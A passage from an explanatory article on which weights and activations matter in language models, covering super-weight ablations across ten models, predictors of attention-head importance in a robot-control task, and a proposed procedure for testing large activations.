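| 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.09% | 721 |

Zeroing one weight did far more damage than zeroing 7,000 others, some of them larger. In this model, weight size is a poor guide to importance, but an activation spike revealed the critical weight.

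However, the massive activation explains only part of the damage. Zeroing the super weight cut the activation by 75%, and restoring the activation recovered about 43% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven test scores after restoration match the original model's to two decimal places, which could be a copying error. On the other five tests, restoration recovered about 31% of the combined loss. The super weight acts at every token, so some of its effect may come from tokens without a massive activation.

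In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) extended the test to ten models. In five, they zeroed weights that Yu and colleagues had located through activation spikes. In the other five, they zeroed the two weights with the largest magnitudes.

| Model | Weights chosen by | Number zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
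| OLMo-1B | Activation spikes | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | Activation spikes | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | Activation spikes | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | Activation spikes | 1 | 8.08 | Infinite |
| Llama-3-8B | Activation spikes | 3 | 7.44 | Infinite |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Weight size | 2 | 8.92 | 8.92 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weight size | 2 | 9.51 | 9.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Weight size | 2 | 11.96 | 11.96 |
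| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Weight size | 2 | 12.21 | 12.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Weight size | 2 | 24.08 | 24.04 |

All five models in the first group collapsed, and none in the second group changed noticeably. The two groups contain different models, so the table alone can't show that the selection method caused the difference. The models in the second group might have no super weights.

But that explanation is hard to accept for LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. Both models collapsed when Owen and colleagues zeroed their massive activations, yet zeroing each model's two largest weights had no effect.

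Subramanian and colleagues also ran 1,000 short texts through OLMo-1B and found that the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in every text. They zeroed only two weights in that model, and a consistent spike doesn't by itself show that the weight behind it is critical. Tzanakakis and colleagues removed weight rows from 22 models and found that the rows varied widely in importance, although most had exceptionally large outputs.

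### Activation norm and three other predictors

Combining several measurements doesn't necessarily predict importance well either. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) tested four predictors of importance on 32 attention heads from one layer of Gemma 4 31B. The task was to control a simulated robot that moves cubes, using Gemma's frozen weights with a small trained interface around them.

Bektursun zeroed one attention head at a time and recorded the drop in the robot's success rate, which was 63.3% with all heads intact. The drop averaged 25.9 points but varied widely between heads. Bektursun tried to predict it from four measures: the norm of the head's activations, how much that norm varied, the norm of the head's output weights, and how strongly the head attended to matching words in English text. Together they explained 15% of the variance in the drop, and none was statistically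 significant.

Even 15% is about what chance would produce, because four random predictors of 32 values explain 13% of the variance on average. Measurement noise can't account for most of the remaining variance, because estimating each success rate from 30 attempts would produce roughly a fifth of the variation between heads.

Zeroing one head that Bektursun had singled out lowered the score by 53.3 points. Zeroing the three heads closest to it in activation norm lowered the score by 18.9 points on average, compared with 45.6 for the three closest in output-weight norm. This suggests that output weights may predict importance better than activation size does, but three heads are too few to settle the question, and the regression on all 32 heads found no such advantage.

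The regression also treated activation norm and weight norm as separate predictors. A score like Wanda's multiplies them, and that product might still predict better. Since the task was robot control, the same heads might rank differently when the model predicts text.

### A procedure for testing large activations

These results suggest using cheap scores to choose what to test and ablation to measure importance:

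1. **Shortlist by size.** Record each activation's magnitude, its multiple of the median, and its mean and standard deviation at the same position and dimension across texts. Include the first token, punctuation and the BOS token if the model normally uses one. Add some medium-sized and ordinary activations, so that the test can reveal whether size is a poor guide.
2. **Estimate the effect.** Use activation size times column length for values that go straight into a matrix, and activation change times gradient for small changes such as mean replacement. Add any activation that scores highly despite its modest size. Don't drop a massive activation because its gradient is small.
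3. **Ablate with controls.** Replace each shortlisted activation with zero and with its own mean, first individually and then as a group. Compare the damage with that from equally many ordinary activations and, where possible, from a change of equal length. Then calculate the correlation between size and damage among the large activations alone.
4. **Repeat on other inputs and models.** Choose the activations on one set of texts and measure the damage on another. In each new model, define "large" relative to that model's other activations and run the ablations again.
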